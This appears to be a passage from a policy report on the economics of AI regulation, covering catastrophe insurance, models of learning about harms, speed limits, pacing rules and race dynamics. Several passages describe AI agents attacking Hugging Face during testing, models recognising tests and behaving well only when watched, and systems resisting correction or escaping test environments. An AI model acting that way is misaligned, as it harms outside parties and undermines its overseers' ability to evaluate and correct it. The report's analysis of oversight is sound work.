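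Unreliable estimates matter less for some guardrails than for others. In the first section, a perfect release test that cost 1 was worth imposing if the chance of danger was above about 0.5%, while withholding the model was worthwhile only above 4.8%. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% and someone who thinks it is 20% can therefore agree on the test but not on withholding the model. The estimates would matter even more for a long global pause.

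### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers usually estimate risks from past losses, but there are none for an AI catastrophe. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* gives this as the reason neither buyers nor sellers of insurance know how to price the danger. An organisation that writes standard terms for the industry has published a template that excludes damage caused by generative AI from many claims.

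*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a way to start without past losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government agreed to share the cost of extreme terrorist attacks with insurers. Each year since 2016, the Treasury has also described an imaginary attack and asked insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane loaded with fuel into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and how long the cloud service stays down.

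The insurers estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers, and work out how much they and the government would each pay. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. The losses exceeded $240 billion in one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

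Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI disasters. They expect it to give regulators cost estimates and build expertise through repetition. Writing the scenarios would also prompt officials to think of countermeasures they could adopt immediately. They concede that an AI disaster could be global and could set off others, so the exercise might have to grow until it barely resembled the original. But they point out that people also considered terrorism uninsurable in late 2001, and there is now a large market for terrorism insurance.

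A decision requires estimates of both a catastrophe's cost and its probability, but the exercise would supply only the cost, because that is all insurers estimate when they are given a finished scenario. If the government chooses the scenario and nobody has to estimate its probability, it is hard to see how the discipline of underwriting would play down the least plausible catastrophes and calm excessive fears, as Carpenter and colleagues expect.

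A real market could also take a long time to develop. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still have no good way to verify how careful their customers are. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents to provide the missing figures on how often losses occur and how large they are. The database would help with common failures, and the Treasury's method would help with disasters on the scale of a ruined port or a week without cloud computing. Neither would help much with extinction, because there would be no past cases to count and no insurer left to pay.

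## Whether warnings arrive in time to be used

There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk, so a government that waits to regulate depends on some lesser sign of danger coming first. In example B, waiting was the better choice only if the government was likely to learn the truth while it could still impose the guardrail. Economists have modelled this problem in several ways, and their advice differs mainly because they assume different things about how people find out that a technology is dangerous.

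### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, they become known at an unpredictable time, and every sector using the technology then suffers damage. Some of those sectors can switch back, but others cannot.

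The model assumes that damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, since a system that writes more persuasively can also spread disinformation more effectively. It also assumes that people learn about harmful uses as time passes, no matter how few sectors have adopted the technology. Each year in which no harmful use appears slightly lowers the estimated chance that any exist. In the paper's numerical example, that chance starts at 20%, and harmful uses, if they exist, take 20 years on average to appear. If none has appeared, the chance falls to about 13% after 10 years, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40.

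A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain this year is greater than

μ × λ × η × the lasting loss from being stuck,

where μ is the current chance that harmful uses exist, λ is the yearly rate at which they would come to light, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. As μ falls, more sectors pass this test. Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting where the potential damage is smallest.

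Adoption can also be very slow. Suppose damage would be one to five times a sector's output, half of the sectors would be stuck, and the old technology improves by 2% a year. The economy should then take about 40 years to fully adopt a new technology that improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

It can make sense to wait longer to adopt a faster-growing technology, because its damage would grow faster too. The example discounts the future at 4% a year. If damage grows by 2.6% a year, its present value falls by only 1.4% a year, so a permanent loss counts as much as 71 years of damage at today's level. If damage grows by 3.8%, it counts as much as 500 years. This delays adoption mainly in the most dangerous sectors. Where the damage would be less than the sector's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt earlier. Solving the paper's equation shows that the safest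 sector should adopt the faster-growing technology after about 9 years and the slower-growing one after about 18.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are not a timetable for AI. The example starts with both technologies equally productive, so waiting sacrifices almost no output in the early years. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk, to allow for lesser harms, and they advise caution in interpreting their conclusions. They also measure damage in lost output and let some sectors recover, so their model does not describe extinction.

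In this model, private companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors might also adopt it in the wrong order, since disinformation could be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage its companies cause others, would correct both mistakes. A single tax could delay adoption in every sector but not change the order. If separate taxes are impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough, and allowing it in the others.

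### Learning only through use

All this assumes that people can learn about the danger without using the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that harm shows up only in use, and is more likely to show up with wider use. Slowing adoption would then also slow learning about the dangers. Economic Policy's summary of the paper, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, describes this as turning the precautionary argument "on its head".

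Suppose people can use a technology for two periods. In this invented example, full use brings a benefit of 10 in each period, and also causes harm of 40 in each period if the technology is dangerous. If people could learn nothing about the danger, they should use it only when the chance of danger is below 25%.

Suppose that full use in the first period would reveal any danger and that people could then withdraw the technology. If the chance of danger is 30%, the first period brings an average loss of 2. But the technology has a 70% chance of proving safe and bringing 10 in the second period, which is worth 7 on average, so trying it is worth 5 overall. On these figures, trying it is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is below 40%.

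If people cannot withdraw a technology, they should often begin with partial use. In Gans's model, using a dangerous technology at half scale gives a 50% chance of discovering the danger. This table shows how much people should use the technology in the first period, ignoring discounting.

| Chance of danger | No learning | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
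| **20%** | Full use | Full use | 67% of full use |
| **26%** | None | Full use | 47% of full use |
| **35%** | None | Full use | None |

When use is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes optimists more cautious and pessimists more willing to experiment. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 20% would use the technology fully if there were nothing to learn, but with learning possible, they limit their use to avoid being stuck with a dangerous technology. Someone who puts it at 26% would otherwise reject the technology, but tries some of it to find out whether it is dangerous. In the version published in *Economic Policy*, Gans (2025) kept the general conclusion that learning through use favours faster adoption.

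In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) accepts that laboratories can find some harms before products are in use, as they do with drugs and building materials. They do less well when the harm depends on how people react. Generative AI makes it harder to assess students, which could discourage them from working, but over time it may also give them personal tuition, which a short trial could miss. Instead of a pause, Gans recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage. He would also invest in ways to reduce harm after it appears, such as cybersecurity, and in alternative kinds of AI that people could switch to.

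*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a rule for the intermediate case, in which a limited trial can reveal the danger. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a trial. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the system or must withdraw it.

Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman partly because they have different harms in mind. In Gans's model, harm is proportional to use. This is reasonable for job losses and misinformation, which he says are the kinds of harm behind recent calls for regulation. But a single copy of a system that escaped human control might do all the harm, so limited use would not limit the damage.

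### Learning that only the developer sees

In both of these models, everyone learns the same things at the same time. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) instead assume that the developer learns more than the regulator, and that the regulator does not know how much more. The developer is also more willing to take risks, either because others would bear part of the harm or because it is racing against rivals. Both learn something as the technology is developed further, but neither can undo that development.

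Koh and Sanguanmoo then look for the kind of learning that would be worst for society, which they call weak optimism. Each quiet period raises the developer's confidence just enough to make it willing to go on. Someone who cared about all the harm would stop given the same evidence.

In an invented example, a company can expand an AI system in five steps, each of which brings a benefit of 10 if the system is safe. If the system is dangerous, each step harms the company and does three times as much harm to society as a whole. The chance that the system is dangerous starts at 20%. After each step, a dangerous system has a 20% chance of producing a clear warning, and a safe system never produces one. The last three columns show the chance of danger if no warning has appeared so far, and the highest chances of danger at which the company and society would each break even on the next step.

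| Step | Harm to the company if dangerous | Chance of danger after no warnings | Highest chance the company accepts | Highest chance society should accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10 | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| **2** | 50 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 6.3% |
| **3** | 62.5 | 13.8% | 13.8% | 5.1% |
| **4** | 78 | 11.3% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| **5** | 98 | 9.3% | 9.3% | 3.3% |

Everyone should want the company to take the first step. After that, the company's confidence rises just fast enough for it to continue, while the chance that the system is dangerous stays far above what society should accept. The absence of warnings is also poor evidence of safety, because a dangerous system has a 41% chance of producing no warning at any of the four opportunities.

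Society gains 2 on average from the first step and loses 16 on each of the others, for a total of −62. Without warnings to wait for, the company would still put the chance of danger at 20% after the first step. That is too high for it to take the second, so it would stop, and society would keep its gain of 2. Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that "a little learning is dangerous", since it can leave society worse off than no learning. In the example, adding steps would increase the loss without limit.

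Better warnings would reverse the result. If a dangerous system had an 80% chance of revealing itself after each step, all five steps together would be worth about 26 to society. The result therefore depends heavily on how likely a dangerous system is to produce a warning, and counting years without one does not measure that likelihood. Koh and Sanguanmoo expect weak optimism to arise naturally when harm is rare and extreme, as with an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe. They think this optimism may explain why some AI scientists warn about powerful systems and keep building them.

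### A limit that moves with the regulator's knowledge

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a hard limit on how far the company may develop or deploy the technology, with no extra tax below it. The regulator sets the limit it would choose if it ran the project itself using its own evidence, and changes the limit as that evidence changes. In the example, it would allow the first step and forbid the second. Passing a test could justify the second step if safe systems always passed and dangerous ones passed no more than about 27% of the time, because a pass would then lower the chance of danger to the 6.3% that society should accept.

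The moving limit gives the best possible guarantee against the worst case. The company might know nothing that the regulator does not, and then no rule could do better than letting the regulator choose how far to go. So no rule can guarantee a better outcome than the regulator's own choice, and the moving limit guarantees at least that. If the company goes all the way to the limit, the outcome is exactly what the regulator would have chosen. If the company stops earlier, it must have seen something worrying, and evidence that worries a company with a high tolerance for risk would worry the regulator too, so the company's private knowledge can improve the outcome but cannot make it worse.

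A tax gives no such guarantee. In the example, a tax of 6.25 on the second step would make the company stop exactly when society should want it to. But a company that bore only half as much of the harm would pay the same tax and go ahead whenever the chance of danger was no more than about 11%. A regulator that does not know how much harm a company expects to bear cannot tell whether the tax is high enough.

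A drawback of the limit is that it also stops some companies that have excellent private evidence that their technology is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept this because the regulator cannot tell such a company from a weakly optimistic one. They think governments should plan for the worst case with risky technologies because it is both plausible and extremely bad, though they don't think governments should usually plan this way.

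Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, extend the argument to people who learn both by using the technology and by waiting. The limit becomes a cap on scale at each date, which the regulator raises quickly, slowly or not at all as it learns. A company that stays below the cap can still remain small if bad news arrives later, which also benefits society. The same kind of limit is still best if researchers can use the extra time to make a dangerous technology safe. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. The earlier paper explains part of the reason. If a company stopped early in the hope of getting easier terms, the regulator would take that as a sign of danger and refuse.

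Few of the 2026 proposals fit this description. Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait is a speed limit, but its length does not depend on what anyone learns during it. The safety thresholds he would add come closer to fitting the description.

The theory leaves practical problems unsolved. Somebody has to measure how far a technology has advanced and enforce the cap, and Koh and Sanguanmoo say that who should decide is a question for democratic debate. The regulator also needs its own estimate of the chance of danger to know where to set the limit. Their guarantee covers surprises about what the company knows and wants, but not cases where the regulator's own evidence is misleading.

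In the 2026 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo also say that, in hindsight, the 2023 open letter was premature in asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. Their first reason is that continued scaling has taught people a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers, which is an argument for learning by doing. Their second is that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm. But by their own account of weak optimism, three years without a disaster is modest evidence if disasters are rare. The paper is dated 2 June 2026, so it does not take into account the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents the next month.

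### How much evidence is enough

Some of the dispute over the evidence dilemma is about what the evidence has to prove. Rinehart, who would wait for problems to arise, wants evidence of harm, while Bengio wants evidence of safety. Both could call their policy evidence-based, but when the evidence is thin, they will reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

A government can ask whether the evidence moves the chance of danger past the break-even point, which was 4.8% in this report's first table, instead of requiring proof of harm or safety. Suppose officials put the chance of danger at 1.5%, then see a warning that is four times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. The chance of danger rises to about 5.7%, so they should restrict the system, although it is still about 94% likely to be safe. Officials who required proof of harm would ignore this warning, while those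 who required proof of safety would have restricted the system before the warning came, when release was the better choice.

Developers often say that gradual release will supply the evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote Sam Altman arguing that it is the best way to make AI safe, and Dario Amodei saying that Anthropic monitors its models continuously to avoid being taken by surprise. Gradual release is good at revealing common harms that people can recover from. But Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that the possibility of learning is not reassuring by itself, because poor warnings can encourage a developer to go further than it would have without any. They add that computer scientists disagree about how much testing can reveal about AI safety. Anthropic's tests of biological risk, for example, were inconclusive.

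A government needs evidence about the effects of regulation as well as evidence about danger. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) points out that regulation, like the technology it regulates, has both benefits and risks. People often can't tell how companies will respond to a rule until it is in force. Gans's argument about AI therefore applies to guardrails as well, since a government that waits to regulate also postpones learning how to do it.

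### Warnings and responses in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a clear warning by most standards, because AI agents damaged systems outside the company that was testing them. Anthropic and others disclosed further breaches, and some companies paused part of their work and later resumed it. AI workers, Amodei and state legislators called for a slowdown or for ways to achieve one, and on 29 September the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies.

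OpenAI's internal test revealed the danger before any release, as testing is supposed to, but the test itself did the damage. Gans treats delay as the only downside of learning in a laboratory, and his distinction between the laboratory and the real world weakens when a system can escape the laboratory. Anyone who tests more dangerous systems needs to contain them first and cannot assume that a test is a safe way to check the containment.

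The disclosures also fit Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption that developers learn before the public does. When a company reports a breach, the public learns about that one but not how many others the company has missed or kept quiet. A month without reports may therefore be very weak evidence that no breaches occurred.

Tests could also become less informative as models improve. Bengio and colleagues found that models are getting better at telling tests from real use. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 50% chance of showing it in a test. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 5%. But if a dangerous model recognised the test half the time and behaved well whenever it did, it would pass 75% of the time, and a pass would lower the chance of danger only to about 8%. A regulator that kept giving a pass the same weight would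 raise its limit too soon.

The response was fairly quick, but little of it was binding. Companies can pause within days but can also restart when they choose. The accord came about two months after the attack, whereas the EU's AI Act took years, but the accord is voluntary. In November, Amodei was still describing what a law might contain. The government can act quickly with legal force when it already has the authority, as its use of export controls showed. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* warns of a system that "can detect but not respond", and recommends rules in separate modules, with several triggers for action. Separate modules would make it easier to update one rule without reopening the rest, but the triggers are only useful if someone is obliged to act on them.

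Some companies were willing to make sacrifices. Anthropic postponed training its next model by about two months, and companies that paused lost time to any rivals that did not. But these companies acted voluntarily, could absorb the delay, and were responding to an attack that did limited damage. Their decisions are weak evidence of what they would do if stopping meant losing the lead for good, or if a rival took the warning as a reason to speed up.

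It is much less certain what the attack implies about the risk of catastrophe. People recovered from it, and it was far from a permanent loss of control. How much it should change someone's estimate depends on how much more likely they think such an attack would be if AI were heading for catastrophe than if it were going to remain controllable. Someone who thinks it was twice as likely should raise a 10% estimate to about 18%, while someone who thinks careless testing would have led to such an attack either way should not change their estimate.

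Even the first of these people is still far from certain that AI is dangerous, but the change could affect what they should do. At a 10% chance of danger, the government in example B should act at once if its chance of losing the guardrail exceeds about 23%. At an 18% chance of danger, that threshold falls to about 12%. The attack could therefore justify a guardrail that was not worth imposing in June, even though it doesn't prove that a catastrophe is coming.

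Surviving one warning doesn't show that the next will be as easy to survive. Small incidents would help people prepare if AI systems failed in small ways before they failed in large ones. But if a system behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction, there might be no relevant small incidents, and the year before a large failure would look like earlier years.

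## Whether slowing down buys safety

A government that takes a warning seriously may slow AI development. A slowdown gives people more time to prepare, but it also exposes them for longer to the dangerous systems that already exist. Whether it makes anyone safer depends on how researchers use the time and what rivals do during it.

### Danger per month and danger per advance

A slowdown increases the total state hazard, which builds up over time, but doesn't change the step hazard, because developers still make the same advances.

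Suppose, with invented figures, that AI passes through three levels of capability and spends six months at each. The state hazard is 0.1% a month at the lowest level, 0.5% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. Each of the three advances carries a step hazard of 5%.

| | Full speed | Half speed, nothing learned | Half speed, research halves every hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State hazard** | 15.6% | 31.2% | 15.6% |
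| **Step hazard** | 15% | 15% | 7.5% |
| **Total hazard** | 30.6% | 46.2% | 23.1% |
| **Chance of catastrophe** | 26% | 37% | 21% |

If H is the total hazard, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), which is a little less than H because an existential catastrophe can happen only once. If nobody learns anything, going at half speed raises the risk from 26% to 37%. Slowing down breaks even if protection developed in the extra time cuts every hazard by about a third. Bostrom's condition for waiting is a similar comparison, in which the harm from delay is ordinary deaths.

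Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on when it happens. Six more months at the lowest level add 0.6 points of hazard, while six more at the highest add 12. If those months produced research that cut all later hazards by a tenth, the delay would be worthwhile at the lowest level but not at the highest.

### When faster growth is safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that earlier models treated stagnation as perfectly safe. If a dangerous technology already exists, a society that stops progressing remains exposed to it indefinitely. Suppose nuclear weapons carry a 0.1% yearly risk of ending civilisation until people develop a reliable defence, which is 100 years away at today's pace. The total risk is then about 10%. Doubling the pace would reduce that risk to about 5%, while stopping progress would make a catastrophe almost certain eventually.

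Growth can also lower risk, because richer people will give up more for safety. Risk may then rise at first and fall later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". A society that grows more slowly than this rate loses both consumption and safety.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for exceptions. In an earlier version of their paper (2024), they found that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly enough or speed itself adds enough danger. The later version, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), discusses dangerous experiments. Doing them sooner does not change their total risk unless the hazard rises more than in proportion to speed. That might happen if developers had no time to study one system before training the next. If doubling the speed quadrupled the monthly step hazard,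 going at half speed would halve the total step hazard in the table, from 15% to 7.5%. The chance of catastrophe would still be 32%, compared with 26% at full speed, so even then slowing down would lower the risk only if it also produced some protection.

The 2024 result is about speeding up all technology equally. A rule that slows capability research but not safety research also changes which technologies arrive first, so the paper is a better argument against general stagnation than against slowing AI alone. It still gives some reason to avoid a very long delay, especially for someone who expects advanced AI to supply defences against pandemics or nuclear war.

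### Four ways to pace development

The AI Futures Project proposes four rules that the US government could impose on leading AI companies. The percentages are its examples.

| Rule | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Companies may stockpile training data for later |
| **Compute floors** | At least 70% of computing power serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | Most of the extra time comes at low levels of capability |
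| **Older models only** | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors have to recognise when a model is helping with AI research |
| **Risk cap** | Each company stays below a 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors | Companies can press the assessors, and a government can abuse their judgements |

The group would start with the pause, which needs little preparation, then use either the compute floors or the older-models rule before moving towards the risk cap. It thinks the cap would work best if assessors were competent. A cap would reward a company for making its systems safer as well as for slowing down. The company could, for example, use a less efficient design that people understand better, or withdraw a model that misbehaved.

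Companies would have to publish the safety research because regulators cannot easily tell it from capability research. A company that used this computing power to improve its products would pay the whole cost but would have to share the results with its competitors.

A limit of 1% a month is very loose by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project notes that US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. Its members agree that strict pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate coding, and their median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict pacing would do much good today, but all of them would start with moderate trials.

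### Promising both safety and speed

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a limit on delay. The limit on delay is meant to stop a rival from overtaking. The regulator has to make both promises before anyone knows how much protection a month of safety research provides.

Gan takes the figures from the AI Futures Project's worked example. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The chance of an irreversible AI takeover on the way is 75%. The AI Futures Project offered that number only "for the sake of example", and it is a judgement rather than a measurement. The regulator allows 12 months of delay, so companies have 30 months in all. The calculation then has four steps:

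1. Without protection, the state hazard of the final model is about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Safety research must therefore halve that hazard about 5.8 times.
3. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months.
4. Meeting the ceiling takes at least 17 months of the 30 available.

If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the same halvings would take about 34 months and nobody could keep both promises. Keeping both might be possible if productivity were at least 57% of the assumed value, but even that figure is optimistic because it leaves no computing power for building the AI.

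Gan also describes a policy that does leave some room for error. A company uses all its computing power for safety research for 12 months, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Because its computing power doubles every six months, development research that would have taken half of it now takes only an eighth, and the rest goes to more safety research. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed.

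At exactly that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the original example. Customers get nothing until month 30 and lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the assumed value, a policy with 7.5 months of initial research would also leave a risk of about 8%, but customers would lose only 4.1%.

The 8% is only as reliable as the assumed productivity, which Gan did not measure either. He chose the value at which a year's pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, because the AI Futures Project had suggested that a risk cap might lower the risk to 40%. If the true productivity is below 69% of that value, the policy exceeds the ceiling.

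The 8% risk depends on a policy that keeps the hazard far below the ceiling most of the time. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%.

If the 75% is far too high, the same ceiling would be much easier to meet. On Gan's equations, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10%, the final model would need only about two halvings, which would take about six months. Unlike a fixed period of delay, a fixed ceiling therefore takes less time to meet if the danger turns out to be small.

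### What happens if safety research fails

The compute floors and the older-models rule set how fast companies can go, regardless of how safety research is going. Gan adjusted both rules to use the full year of delay, which for the older-models rule meant barring research models less than 21 months old instead of nine. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, the floors raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points and the older-models rule raises it by about 17. The older-models rule does worse because it adds most of its time near the end, when the state hazard is highest.

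A 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by about 5 percentage points even if nobody learned anything from it, because computing power would keep growing during the pause and companies would later pass through the most dangerous levels more quickly. This assumes that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If rapid advances are disproportionately dangerous, the rush after a pause could raise the risk instead, which is one of Bostrom's objections to pauses.

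When safety research works, the best time for a pause depends on how well early findings carry over to later models. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late, when AI systems can help with the research. In Gan's main scenario, the best time is at the start. A 12-month pause then, with capability researchers' computing power moved to safety, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, because everything learned protects all the later models, including those in the last three months of the full-speed schedule, when three-quarters of the danger comes.

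Gan also tried a version in which the strongest models make safety research three times as productive and half of what people learn at the start is useless by the end. The best time to pause then moves to just after month 9, but waiting until then lowers the risk only to 27%, from 30% for pausing immediately. In this model, therefore, pausing too early adds fairly little risk compared with pausing at the best time, while pausing in the final weeks raises the overall risk.

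### The pressure to deploy first

Gan models the rival only as a fixed limit on delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. If a slowdown could last only six months, both promises would be possible only if safety research were at least 72% as productive as Gan assumes.

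*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals who can each choose to deploy first. Suppose, again with invented figures, that deploying AGI costs 10 and has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, the first to deploy wins a prize of 100 and the other gets nothing. If it fails, the result is a catastrophe in which each rival loses 200, whoever caused it.

Whoever deploys first has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 − 10, or −60. The second has an expected payoff of −0.5 × 200, or −100. Each would therefore rather go first, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. Raising the loss from the catastrophe to 2,000 changes the payoffs to −960 and −1,000, so going first is still better by 40. The size of the catastrophe does not affect this difference because both suffer the same loss.

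Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, going first is better than coming second if the prize is above 20, but deploying is better than having no AGI at all only if it is above 220. A worse catastrophe widens this range without making anyone more careful.

Fear of catastrophe can even make developers hurry. If one side thinks its rival has only a 40% chance of success, its expected loss from coming second is 120 rather than 100. The strongest reason to race therefore belongs to a developer who is very worried about catastrophe and trusts nobody else to prevent it.

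Tan concludes that small disasters would not stop the race unless they led to new rules, because they would only make people think a catastrophe would be worse than they had expected. But a disaster might convince developers that their own system is likely to fail, which in Tan's model discourages them from going first. If the chance of success fell from 50% to 5%, the prize needed to make going first worthwhile would rise from 20 to 200, and both sides in the example would hold back. Some companies briefly paused in 2026 after AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

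The model also assumes that if one side waits, the other will deploy. Tan discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides hold back if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the advantage of being first. He argues that their model applies before a race begins, while his applies once a race is under way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) denies that countries were racing to AGI and warns that a country that starts to race may prompt its opponent to race too. Each model could be right about its own stage, in which case restraint is easier to arrange before a race begins.

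### Whether restraint hands over the lead

Amodei's worry that authoritarian states would overtake a country that paused is a serious objection even if a slowdown would make AI safer. Suppose a slowdown would cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points but raise the chance of an authoritarian state taking the lead by 20 points. The slowdown would be worthwhile only if an authoritarian lead were less than half as bad as the catastrophe.

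The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could slow down for a while and speed up again if China were about to overtake it. Slowing down would also leave Chinese companies with weaker American models to copy. Since US companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments, racing ahead might give China the same capabilities soon afterwards. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it mattered.

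The argument about theft is the most persuasive of these, because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model. Speeding up again is risky because the government would have to notice in time that its lead was disappearing, and companies would then be rushing through the later, more dangerous stages. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a country that is not racing has other ways to stop an opponent that is, but they would have to work quickly.

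### Changing the incentives

Verification would let a country that was well ahead confirm that its rival could not deploy soon, so it could take the time to be careful. Tan warns that verification could have the opposite effect near the end of the race, because a country that learned it was about to lose might deploy an unsafe system at once.

He therefore suggests sharing the benefits of winning as well. In the example, both sides would hold back if the loser were sure of getting more than 40% of the benefits. But the loser might not believe the promise, because the winner in Tan's model becomes so dominant that nobody could force it to share.

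Liability makes failure worse for whoever deploys. If whoever deployed an unsafe system lost an extra 100, the prize needed to make going first worthwhile would rise from 20 to 120, and neither side would deploy for a prize of 100. To make them as careful as someone who counted the harm to both, the extra loss would have to be 400, twice what each side would lose in the catastrophe. Tan admits that nobody could put up such a sum for human extinction. He proposes collecting a deposit beforehand, which a developer would forfeit by deploying without an independent safety certificate. A government could demand this from companies under its own laws, but no authority could collect it from both the United States and China.

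Shared limits would avoid some of these problems because neither country would have to fall behind. *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, has the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group thinks a country acting alone could gain about a year at most, while an agreement could gain years or decades. According to Semafor, accelerationists who dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity have criticized the plan. But a delay could be worthwhile even if that outcome were far from certain.

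The more practical worry is that the agreement might collapse, leaving countries free to turn all their spare computing power to AI development at once. The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to address this. Without some such safeguard, AI could progress faster after a long agreement failed than if countries had never signed it.

### What researchers could measure

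Better evidence about safety research would make these decisions easier. In Gan's scenario, evidence that safety research was at least as productive as assumed, rather than only 69% as productive, would cut the cost to customers by about two-thirds. Gan points out that Amodei's optimism about studying today's models does not give regulators a number to use.

Researchers can't directly measure whether a new safety method makes existential catastrophe less likely. They could instead measure how much it reduces smaller failures, such as attempts to escape a test environment or sabotage a task. The results would be hard to interpret if models behaved better because they detected that they were being tested. A method that reduced smaller failures might also have no effect on the rare ones that matter most.

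Researchers could also check whether a method developed on one model still works on the next. The case for an early pause depends heavily on this. If half of the early knowledge became useless as models improved, Gan's policy of a year's research followed by development would need safety research to be more productive than he assumes. The published safety research that the AI Futures Project wants to pilot could provide some evidence, because outsiders could test the methods on later models.

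If most safety methods kept working on new models, a year of safety research before the next large advance could protect every model that followed. An early slowdown would gain much less if researchers had to reinvent the methods for each model, and they would need the time once they had the dangerous system to study.

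## What precaution and its absence have cost with earlier technologies

Nobody has slowed AI development for long enough to measure the harms and benefits of a slowdown. But governments have restricted many other technologies and left others alone for too long, and researchers have tried to count the deaths that followed.

### Closing nuclear power stations

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. Within 14 months the country had stopped all its reactors, which had supplied over 30% of its electricity. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and household electricity prices in the Tokyo region rose by 38%.

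Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, asked whether higher electricity prices caused deaths by leading people to heat their homes less. They used monthly data from Japan's 21 largest cities for 2007–2014. They could compare cities with large and small price increases because prices rose much more in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power.

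A 10% rise in price reduced electricity use by about 3%, and people responded more in winter than in summer. Cold weather raised death rates, and freezing hours raised them more when electricity was more expensive. Temperatures between 0 and 4°C also raised death rates, but higher electricity prices did not clearly add to that effect.

Neidell and colleagues estimate that Japan's nuclear shutdown contributed to 320 extra deaths a year, or 1,280 over four years, in cities with 28% of the population. If the rest of Japan had the same temperatures and responded in the same way, the national total would exceed 4,500. They compare this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, and conclude that the shutdown has contributed to more deaths than the accident.

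That comparison does not show whether the shutdown was a mistake, because closing other reactors could only prevent deaths from future accidents. By the national estimate, higher prices killed about 1,140 people a year, while the accident accounts for about 1,360 deaths in all. Counting deaths alone, the shutdown was therefore worthwhile only if it prevented about five such accidents every six years. Japan's reactors had never had accidents at anything like that rate, though preventing a much worse accident than Fukushima would change the calculation. The evacuation was also a precaution, so excessive caution may have caused some of its 1,232 deaths too.

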